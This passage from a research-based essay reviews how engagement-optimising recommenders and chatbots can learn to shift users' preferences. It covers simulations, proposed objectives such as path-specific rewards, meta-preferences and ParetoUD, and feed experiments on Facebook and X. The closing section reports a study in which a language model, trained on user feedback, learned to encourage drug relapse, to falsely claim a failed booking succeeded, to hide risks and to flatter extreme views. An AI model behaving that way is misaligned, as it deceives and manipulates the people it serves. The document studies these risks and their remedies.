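A system that could learn to tamper may not do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations did not change users' interests. In the two-taste example, the learner with γ = 0.99 meets this definition because it would show only gardening videos if crime videos converted nobody.

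The simulated feed makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on each source. For a "strong left" user, this is 40% for the left-wing source and 10% for each of the others. Whenever the feed shows a left-wing user a right-wing post, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts goes up by a random factor, to a maximum of 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. This rule simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

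The recommender used Q-learning with γ = 0.999. It could observe how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked, but not the user's click probabilities. It trained on five kinds of user, from strong left to strong right.

The learned policy for left-wing users had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the feed, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts and inferred from the clicks which side the user was on. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. For right-wing users, the policy did the same with left and right swapped. Under the rule, the system could not polarise the centrist user, and its recommendations followed that user's existing tastes. The three phases also appeared for four kinds of user not included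 in the training.

The second phase increases total reward for the same reason as the crime videos. Suppose one right-wing post raises the strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to 44%. Showing it instead of a left-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks now and gains 0.04 for each left-wing post shown later, so it increases total clicks if at least eight left-wing posts follow.

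Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that picked sources at random for the first ten posts, then stayed with whichever had the best click rate. It got a similar reward. They find this alarming because training kept producing the tampering policy even though a mostly harmless one did about as well. The result also suggests that tampering added little reward in this environment. It is hard to say how much it added, because the crude policy shows a left-wing user about three right-wing posts in its random phase, and so polarises them a little too. Training the same algorithm with the polarisation rule switched off would give a cleaner comparison and match the paper's definition of exploitation.

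A platform's owner could also change what users want on purpose. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis that builds on this work, Sparr (2022) gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage them to manipulate political opinions. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening now, or even that current methods could do it.

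### Estimating a recommender's effect before anyone uses it

Kasirzadeh and Evans considered rewarding a recommender for the clicks it would have got if the user's interests had not changed, which would remove the benefit of changing them. But a user who became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the system would keep getting a feed built for someone who wasn't. To avoid this, a designer would need to know how the user's interests would have developed without the system.

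Carroll and colleagues try to estimate this from data that every platform already has. Their method learns how preferences change from records of what the site showed and what people chose:

1. A neural network reads a user's history and produces a guess about what the user wants now, in the form of a probability for each possible preference.
2. A fixed rule, the choice model, turns this guess and the next set of items into a predicted choice.
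3. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones. The network never sees anyone's actual preferences.
4. To try out a new recommender, the researchers let it pick the next set of items for a past user, draw a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat.
5. Averaging many such runs gives an estimate of what people would want after using the new recommender.

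The existing recommender has already influenced the users in the records, so a second pair of networks estimates their initial preferences from their later choices, then simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

The method depends on the choice model because preferences can't be observed. Picking a crime video from a page of crime videos is weak evidence of a person's taste, and the choice model determines how much weight that evidence gets. Carroll and colleagues found that the estimates held up when the choice model was somewhat wrong, although larger errors made them worse. The records also need to come from varied recommenders, or the network will have little basis for predicting how people react to a new one.

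### What long-horizon training did to simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, measured in degrees. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between a user's preference and the item the user chooses, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

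Users are more predictable in some parts of the circle than in others. Given equal numbers of perfectly matching and exactly opposite items, a user at 80° picks a matching item about seven times as often as an opposite one. At 270° the ratio is about 3,000, so a recommender gains the most from users there. All users start near 130°. They then tend to adopt preferences they expect their feed to satisfy, a rule that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences.

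The researchers trained a short-horizon recommender with γ = 0 and a long-horizon one with γ = 0.99. When a recommender showed items at random, preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80°. The long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them around the other, more profitable point. The short-horizon recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

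The penalty adds two terms to the reward, with the same weight as ordinary engagement. The first measures how well the chosen items suit the preferences the user started with, and the second measures how well they suit the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives the average total engagement per user, judged by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
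|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the longer horizon raised ordinary engagement by 31%, but users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept preferences much closer to both benchmarks.

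Engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. That left it below the engagement of the ordinary short-horizon recommender. A company that judges its systems by engagement would have no reason to switch.

These recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves. A real company would have to train on the learned model of its users instead, and the penalty worked there too. A long-horizon recommender trained on the learned model with the penalty, then tested on the simulated users, scored 5.48 on ordinary engagement and 5.61 by the users' original preferences. One trained without the penalty scored 6.40 and −1.24.

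The learned model was less reliable at judging how bad a harmful recommender was. For the unpenalised long-horizon recommender trained on true users, it estimated a total of 8.91 across the three measures, but the true total was 6.33. For the one trained on the learned model, it estimated 7.17 instead of 3.36. It still ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones. A company could therefore use such a model to choose between candidates, but would be unwise to approve one because its estimated score exceeded a fixed threshold. The errors are probably largest for recommenders that take users to states the old records rarely cover, as steering recommenders do.

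### The response is part of the program

In both simulations, the researchers wrote the rule by which content changes people, so the results can't support the first two premises. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentives, and that not every real setting will be like that. Their simulated users also can't leave the site or decline to choose anything, which removes the main penalty for annoying them.

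The simulations are better evidence about the training methods. Only the horizon differs between the γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 runs, so the longer horizon caused the larger shift in that environment. Both studies found that a standard algorithm can discover the higher-reward sequence without anyone describing it. But the tasks were tiny. The news feed had three sources and 30 steps, and the other recommender chose from six kinds of page, whereas the learner in *RecoMind* chooses from 100 million items.

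A simulation is also the only place where researchers can check estimated preferences against the true ones. With real users, a company could check only the behaviour the model predicts. For instance, it could forecast what people will choose under a new recommender, give that recommender to a small random group and compare their choices with the forecast. An accurate forecast would make the estimated preferences more credible, although different preferences can sometimes predict the same choices.

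### Which companies train for the long term?

YouTube is the clearest published case of reinforcement learning in a large working recommender, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In a 2019 paper, YouTube's researchers described a policy that chose among roughly a million videos using a summary of the user's watch history. The policy was one part of a larger system, and the main measure of success was the time people spent watching. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Horizon, the reinforcement learning platform Facebook described in 2018, as evidence that major platforms had begun to adopt the approach.

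YouTube's policy had to learn from old records, since trying out an action means showing someone a real video. Like the police records, these reflect earlier choices, so the training has to reweight them. For each recommendation from a given point onwards, the exact correction divides the new policy's probability of making it by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios together. If ten ratios in a row are 2, the weight is 1,024, and a handful of histories dominate the training. YouTube's version keeps only the first ratio, which makes learning steadier but values each video as if the old recommender would choose everything after it.

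The shortcut can hide the benefit of steering. Suppose the old recommender in the two-taste example went back to gardening videos after each crime video, however the viewer reacted. A converted viewer watches only 1 minute of gardening, so crime videos would look like a mistake in the records. To learn that crime videos can increase total watch time, the system has to account for the new policy showing more of them to converted viewers.

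*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) keeps several ratios instead of one. The team, at the Russian company VK, trained a music recommender on a public dataset, with a reward for likes and a smaller one for the share of each track played. They estimate that keeping more ratios increased the total reward per listening session. They also used a model of listeners' reactions to simulate what would follow each candidate track, and chose the track with the highest predicted total reward. This makes the planning explicit, but all the tests were offline, and the gains from planning were estimated with the same model.

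The horizon in this system is short. With γ = 0.9, all later rewards together count for at most nine times as much as one immediate reward of the same size. In the two-taste example, a single video would have to convert more than one viewer in nine for steering to increase total reward. Changing a taste that takes months to shift would bring almost no reward within a session. But a few tracks may be enough to change a mood or a passing curiosity, so changing those could be rewarded within a session.

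*RecoMind* also optimises single sessions. Ben Ayed and colleagues trained a new policy on a simulated user built from the company's existing model of immediate reactions. In a live test on a video platform, the policy increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81% and made sessions with at least ten interactions 4.71% deeper. The simulated user's recent reactions change from one video to the next, but the profile of the person's general interests stays fixed. The policy can therefore learn that one video makes another more appealing, but the simulator can't reward it for changing those general interests.

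Recommenders that use reinforcement learning don't always optimise long-term reward. Matveev and colleagues say that two recently deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, instead use it to make recommendations agree with the scores of a separate ranking model.

*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender that optimises for longer-term outcomes and is already used in several parts of an audio app. It combines the predicted chance that a listener will briefly try a programme with a prediction of how strong a listening habit they will then form with it, which the developers call stickiness. A podcast that people are less likely to try can therefore rank higher if those who do try it keep coming back. The developers assume that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping people form such habits.

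This objective rewards a lasting change in what a person does, as Russell's third premise requires. His worry is broader, since a habit of listening to one podcast doesn't necessarily change a person's opinions or make them easier to please in general. But the stickiness score doesn't distinguish between a habit the listener is glad to have and one they would rather not have.

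## Which changes in preferences count as unwanted influence

Every recommender changes its users' preferences, because people grow fond of some of what they see and tired of the rest. Even a service that chose items at random would have this effect. Teachers, therapists and good arguments also change what people want, and educational apps and therapy chatbots are meant to. A ban on all change would therefore be a bad rule, and it would even require systems to resist changes that came from their users' own lives. Anyone who wants to penalise harmful shifts needs a standard for telling them from the rest.

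Two invented users can serve as a test for any standard of unwanted influence. Nora likes pop songs, but her music app starts playing her dissonant string quartets. She skips them at first, and after six months she loves them. Viktor likes local news, but his news app starts showing him posts about strangers behaving badly. He dislikes them at first, and after six months he opens them before anything else and is angry most evenings. Both apps get more use, and both users now say they like what they get. Most people would welcome Nora's change and regret Viktor's, so a good standard should either distinguish the two changes or give a reason for treating them alike.

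### Closeness to what would have happened anyway

In their 2022 work on steering, Carroll and colleagues name a few kinds of preference change that seem fairly safe, which they call safe shifts, and treat anything far from these as suspect, without trying to define a bad change. To measure the distance, they take each item a user chose and subtract its value under the safe preferences from its value under the user's actual preferences. If a user now rates quartets at 8 but would have rated them at 2 under the safe preferences, each quartet they choose adds 6 to the distance.

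The result depends on which preferences count as safe. The penalty in the simulation used the preferences users started with, which makes any change suspect, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, as a stand-in for natural development. Ideally, the stand-in would be based on people who could take in everything on offer and fully control how their tastes developed, but nobody has data on such people.

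The standard works when a system steers people towards tastes that are easy to satisfy, as the long-horizon recommender did in their simulation. It does worse with Nora, who would probably not have come to love quartets under random recommendations, so it rates her app as badly as Viktor's. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will flag some harmless systems, because no list of safe shifts can be complete, and they intend a flag only as a reason to investigate.

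It can also miss a harmful system, because a random feed can itself be harmful if the catalogue is. If half the writers on Viktor's news app set out to provoke their readers, a random feed would show him outrage half the time, and he might have come to love it anyway. The distance would then be small, and his app would pass.

### Scoring the system on the original user

Another approach removes the system's reward for causing the change, without judging the change itself. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which show how a system's decisions affect its score. Each point in a diagram is a decision, a utility (the score the system tries to raise) or some other variable, and the arrows between points never form a loop. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow from a variable into a decision means that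 the system knows the variable's value when it decides.

For a news recommender, the arrows are as follows:

- The user's original opinions affect the system's model of those opinions, which informs its choice of posts.
- The posts affect clicks directly, because some posts appeal to the user more than others.
- The posts and the original opinions also affect the user's later opinions, and these affect clicks.

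A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its effect on that variable by itself changes its score. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision through the variable to the utility. Here they lead from posts to later opinions to clicks, so the recommender may gain by changing opinions. The diagram shows that the incentive is possible but not how strong it is.

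Everitt and colleagues propose changing the recommender's utility. The designer trains a separate model to predict what the original user would click, and rewards the recommender for predicted clicks. The causal diagram then has no arrow from the user's later opinions to the score, so the recommender gains nothing by changing them. The prediction model must not learn the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

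Suppose Viktor initially clicks on 30% of local news stories and 10% of outrage posts, but would click on 60% of outrage posts after a month of seeing them. A recommender that counts real clicks over a long period can gain by showing him outrage posts for that month. Under the new score, an outrage post is always worth 0.1 clicks, so local news always scores higher.

This remedy has the same drawback as the similar reward that Kasirzadeh and Evans considered. If Nora came to love quartets at concerts with her friends, her app would go on playing pop songs. The remedy also doesn't protect someone who would click on outrage posts from the start. If curiosity led the original Viktor to open 40% of such posts, the app would show him little else. Any change in his tastes would be a side effect, which the concept of an instrumental control incentive doesn't cover.

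### Letting a system follow changes but not profit from causing them

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, address the first of these problems. They call part of a system's environment delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberately manipulating it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective scores an action by all its effects on the reward except those that pass through the delicate part.

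To calculate this score, the designer works out how the delicate part would develop after some default action, then calculates the reward the real action would earn if the delicate part still developed that way. The designer can take the default from a simulation of a trusted policy, a rule about how preferences usually drift, or the assumption that preferences stay as they are now. The default must not depend on the action the system is choosing.

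In a toy problem, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person stayed on the short route, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent treats the short route as clear and takes it.

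Similarly, Nora's app would have no reason to cultivate her taste for quartets, but it would play them once she had come to love them at concerts. An app that had accidentally made Viktor fond of outrage would go on to serve him outrage, because it too starts from his current preferences.

The objective makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but withstands fumbling and even being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences in many directions. But they say this stability could fail if the content that most interests a person now would also radicalise them, because a system could then radicalise them without gaining anything from the change.

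They tested the objective on Krueger and colleagues' toy simulation of a news site, with population-based training as the outer loop. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since a site may fairly win readers by serving them well. When the outer loop scored recommenders as if interests had followed their default course, interests drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. They still drifted because exposure alone raises interest in this simulation. Even random recommendations changed users' interests, and accurate ones changed them more by repeating the same topics.

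Real platforms would also struggle to calculate the score. Experiments alone can't identify it over more than one step, because the designer would have to observe how a person responds to one feed while their preferences develop as if they had seen a different one. Calculating the score therefore requires a simulation or further assumptions about causes. Someone also has to decide which parts of a person's mind are delicate, which is a moral question.

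### What users want to want

None of these three standards takes account of what Nora and Viktor think about their own changes. Ashton and Franklin (2022) make this objection in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. A meta-preference is a preference about a preference. A person may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. People also have wishes about their future tastes, as when someone who dislikes mushrooms would like to enjoy them someday.

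This separates the two cases. If Nora has always wished she understood her father's records, her app has helped her. Refusing to play her quartets would have kept her from changing her tastes as she wanted, which Ashton and Franklin also count as a harm. If Viktor has always wished to be calmer, his app has changed him against his wishes. People also care how they change. They generally welcome changes that come from their own learning, whereas manipulation changes them without their permission.

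Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it. Film classification already does something similar by warning viewers about what a film contains. The system could also tell users what it has inferred about them. A user told that they love 1970s musicals could say that this was a passing mood, and the system could then ignore the choices behind that inference.

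Without such questions, users have to convey what they want on reflection through their clicks. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users whose engagement doesn't match what is good for them. Such a user can teach the algorithm by skipping content she would enjoy now, but this is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. Viktor would have to ignore tempting posts for some time before his feed improved, and people who come to love outrage may be the least likely to do this.

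The main weakness of relying on meta-preferences is that a system might change them first. After six months Viktor may believe that anyone who isn't angry isn't paying attention, and he would then sincerely consent to more outrage. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this and say that nobody knows how easy it would be. They argue that meta-preferences are fairly stable. A fast-food restaurant changes what people want to eat tonight but not their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. Many users also have no relevant meta-preference. If Nora had never thought about quartets, asking her beforehand would not have helped much.

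### Why no formula can tell the two cases apart

Meta-preferences can also conflict over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food, so the assistant has to follow either her earlier request or her later one.

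The paper's formal model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. The paper's version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, meaning the tastes, beliefs and moods that affect how they judge things. The system's actions can change the cognitive state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. That function scores every possible step, including steps taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent how the old Viktor would judge the feed that the new Viktor enjoys.

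A situation is normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have. In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. Each version of Bob scores the two actions differently:

| Who is judging | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
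|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement come closest to scoring each step as the user judges it at the time. Under this rule, showing Bob conspiracy theories at all five steps scores −100 once and 100 four times, for a total of 300, while leaving him alone scores 50. Showing them scores less than leaving him alone over two steps (0 against 20) but more over three (100 against 30). A system with a long enough horizon therefore converts him.

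The paper compares this objective with seven others. The table gives the best policy under each one if Bob starts as his original self.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Convert him, given three steps or more |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Convert him, even with one step |
| Initial reward | Those he started with | Leave him alone |
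| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without influence | Leave him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, ignoring later steps | Leave him alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All he could have, and none may score the policy below inaction | Leave him alone |

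Five of the eight objectives protect Bob, but another example in the paper has exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, and energised Diana scores it at 100. The five objectives that protect Bob also leave Diana on the couch, and the two that convert him nudge her. Nora and Viktor could have these numbers too, and any rule that uses only the numbers would then have to allow both apps or stop both. Adding more facts to the model could distinguish the two cases, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from real people.

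The objectives that protect Bob also have faults. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the initial reward objective keeps him one, and if he loses interest, it converts him back. It can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In another example, Derek most wants to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. The best policy under this objective encourages him until he becomes a poet, then keeps him one against his wishes. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, this system has no incentive to control Derek's feelings, since they don't affect its score. The 2024 paper's definition also counts side effects, so under it the system does have an incentive to influence him.

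The natural shifts objective fails in Derek's case in the same way, because without the system he would have kept his ambition. A myopic system can still choose clickbait, which gets clicks now but loses trust later. A longer horizon may fix this, since the loss of trust eventually lowers the reward, but it also gives the system an incentive to convert Bob. Changing the horizon therefore can't remove every incentive to influence people.

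The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid all these harms, usually by doing nothing. Neither clearly fails in the paper's ratings of five examples. The main objection is that they forbid too much, and how serious that is depends on how bad inaction is. For Diana, the researchers rate leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and find nudging hard to assess. For a music service, never playing anyone an unfamiliar piece would be safe but make the service much less useful.

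ParetoUD permits some influence. It requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable, meaning that every version of the person scores it at least as high as inaction, and it picks a policy that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. If Nora's old self scored an evening of quartets at 12 instead of −100 because she hoped to learn to like them, both her selves would prefer quartets and the app could play them. ParetoUD would still rule out the outrage, because Viktor's old self scores it below inaction. ParetoUD treats the two cases differently here only because Nora's wish to change is part of her score, so it also relies on meta-preferences. The researchers note that their model can express such wishes only indirectly.

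A larger penalty for conversion does not fix real-time reward. Even if the original Bob scored becoming a conspiracy theorist at −1,000 to reflect how terrible he finds it, converting him would still give a higher total over 13 or more steps. If he raised the penalty in line with the horizon, the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. The deeper problem is that the objective adds the scores of two selves as if they were in the same units, an assumption that philosophers dispute.

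Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that designers must either restrict systems to changes that every version of a person would accept or make difficult moral judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic about the second option, since people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

### Limits, reasons and whole populations

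*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the size and speed of influence without trying to decide which changes are good. A system has a total budget for how far it may shift a person's preferences over a given period, and a cap on each step. Both are relative to a baseline policy, which in some contexts may mean minimal intervention. The earth mover's distance is one way to measure the shift. Suppose Nora initially chooses quartets 10% of the time, all other music counts as one unit away from quartets, and the baseline would not change her tastes. A budget of 0.2 would then let the app raise that share to at most 30%.

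The same budget would stop Viktor at 30% outrage. It doesn't distinguish between them, but a slow change gives Viktor time to notice that he is angrier and to object while he still minds. The proposal also has the baseline problem, because the budget doesn't count any harm that the baseline policy would also have done.

The reasons for a change may be a better guide than its size. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift while an AI system is learning from them, and distinguishes legitimate changes, which the system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. For example, if people stop weighing all the information in front of them, a designer could reasonably keep to their earlier judgements. But a gradual shift can also mean that people are working out what they think. By this test, Nora's change looks legitimate if she listens more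 closely than she used to, and Viktor's looks doubtful if he now reacts to headlines without reading the articles. The two kinds of change can look the same in a record of choices, so an app would need evidence about how its users decide.

All of these standards apply to one person at a time, but a change that each person welcomes can still be bad for a society. If a music service taught every listener to love the same composer, each of them might be as pleased as Nora, but other musicians would lose their audience. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers the question at the level of society, examining how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the differences between people and the network that connects them. It also cites Kanwal and Tran, who argued in 2026 that alignment should be about "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution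 of human preferences".

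## Evidence from real platforms and chatbots

Evidence about real systems can support claims of different strength. It may show only that a system influences what people do, such as how long they scroll or which accounts they follow, or it may show that the system influences what they believe or want. Neither is enough to support Russell's argument that training can teach a system to earn more reward by influencing people, because a recommender can change people without having learned to, as one did in Jiang and colleagues' simulation.

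Researchers can test whether feeds influence people by assigning people at random to different feeds. To test whether a system learned to gain from that influence, they would have to compare systems trained in different ways, as Carroll and colleagues did in simulation with short and long horizons. The field experiments on social media feeds changed what people saw but not how the platforms trained their algorithms, so they can't show whether an algorithm learned to exploit its influence.

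### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) measured how one-sided Facebook feeds were in 2020, because critics often blame one-sided feeds for political polarisation. The median American user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. But explicitly political posts made up only 6.9% of the median feed, and only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

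The researchers then ran a three-month experiment on 23,377 consenting users around the 2020 presidential election. For a randomly chosen group, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed. These posts made up 36.2% of the content this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The treated group also saw less uncivil language. They engaged less with like-minded posts in total but were more likely to engage with each one they saw, which is consistent with their preferences staying the same while fewer such posts reached them.

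The experiment had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, which included ideological extremity, evaluations of the candidates, belief in false claims and affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one). The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, a change that would move the median person past about 5% of other people. The effects also did not differ by users' ideology, political sophistication or digital literacy.

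Meta staff worked on the study, but the academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta couldn't block publication. A more important limit is that the experiment only reduced one-sided content, a choice the researchers made partly for ethical reasons, so it can't show what an increase would do.

During the same election, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one, which lists posts newest first. According to the summary in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), users spent less effort on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. The experiment on like-minded posts also found an effect on behaviour but not on beliefs.

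### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that removing an algorithm might be the wrong test. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

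Before the study began, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on and others switched it off. The table compares those who switched with those who stayed on their old feed. Differences are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
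|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2* | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7* | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5* | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4* | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7* | +0.2 |

An index combining all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations when people switched the algorithm on (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). About 85% of participants said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed, so the effect on people who did change feeds is probably a little larger. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarisation or which party people supported. The X and Facebook results therefore agree on polarisation, but only X's algorithm changed opinions on policy priorities and current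 events, which Gauthier and colleagues think may be less rigid.

The researchers attribute the one-sided result to changes in which accounts users followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media, and people who used it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following them after switching to the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts. Switching an algorithm off reveals only the effects that wear off, so an experiment that does this can find no difference even if the original effects were large. Brown and colleagues' theory of retraining allows for such lasting effects.

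Another explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. Users on the chronological feed had left the default, and the algorithm may affect such users more. The experiment assigned people at random within each group, so it gives sound evidence of how switching the algorithm on affected chronological-feed users. The effect might differ for the other 76%.

In the experiment, switching on X's algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted users' views, but a system that only ranks posts by immediate responses could do both. If conservative activists' posts attract more replies, such a system would promote them whether or not readers' opinions change. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the algorithm learned to change opinions because doing so increased engagement.

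Other studies suggest that the order of posts can affect feelings as well as attention. An experiment published in 2025, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down within X's algorithmic feed. The change influenced affective polarisation. *An engine not a camera* used the same technique to measure clicks on search results. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users rated how each tweet made them feel about their own political group and the opposing one. Tweets that the engagement-based algorithm picked made them feel better about their own group and worse about the other than tweets from a chronological timeline did. These ratings measure feelings at the time of reading, which may fade within weeks.

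Gauthier and colleagues also cite studies of YouTube's and Google's algorithms that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which personalised results increasingly repeat one point of view. Studies that use automated accounts to imitate viewers can show what a site recommends, but not whether the recommendations change people's opinions. To measure that, researchers have to alter what real viewers see.

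### What short feed experiments can't detect

All these experiments compare people who share one platform, so they miss any effect on the platform as a whole. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes this limitation in the experiment by Guess and colleagues, since ranking algorithms may change what people write. Suppose that angry posts would make up 10% of posts on a site without its algorithm. Writers learn that the algorithm rewards anger, and the share rises to 20%. The algorithm then puts those posts near the top, so they make up 30% of what its users see. Someone moved to a chronological feed still sees 20%. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a 10-point difference in exposure, although the algorithm raised exposure by 20 points.

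A slow change is also hard to detect in three months. The Facebook experiment would have missed an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. If that effect recurred every three months and never faded, it would add up to a full standard deviation in five years. No experiment has shown this kind of build-up, and the effect could just as well level off after the first few weeks.

Finally, an average can hide a large effect on a few people. If a feed moved 2% of its users by one standard deviation and did not affect the others, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues looked for differences between several groups and found none, but they could only compare groups they had thought to measure. An experiment with language models shows that a model can learn to find the unusual people during training.

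### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

Companies that run chatbots collect ratings from users, often as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such data are free and reflect what users like, which makes them attractive for training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what this could teach a model, using simulated users in place of real ones. The loop works like this:

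1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had trained to behave safely, talks with thousands of simulated users.
2. Another language model plays the users and rates the replies.
3. Training makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.
4. The updated model talks with users again, and the cycle repeats until the ratings stop rising.

The researchers built four settings in which harmful replies could earn good ratings.

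| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs again | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky act, such as trying smoking | The good experience users had if they went ahead | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
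| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy and political settings, the model adapted to what users already wanted, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. In the advice setting, the model steered undecided simulated users. It changed what they did, and their new experience raised its later ratings. This is the strongest claim about influence, and it was shown in a working language model. But the researchers wrote the rule that made the risky act pleasant, and they call this setting unrealistic.

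The conversations had only one or two exchanges, so the result, like the one in the newspaper example, didn't depend on a long horizon. Training over as many as ten exchanges did not significantly increase the harm, apparently because the training method was too unstable.

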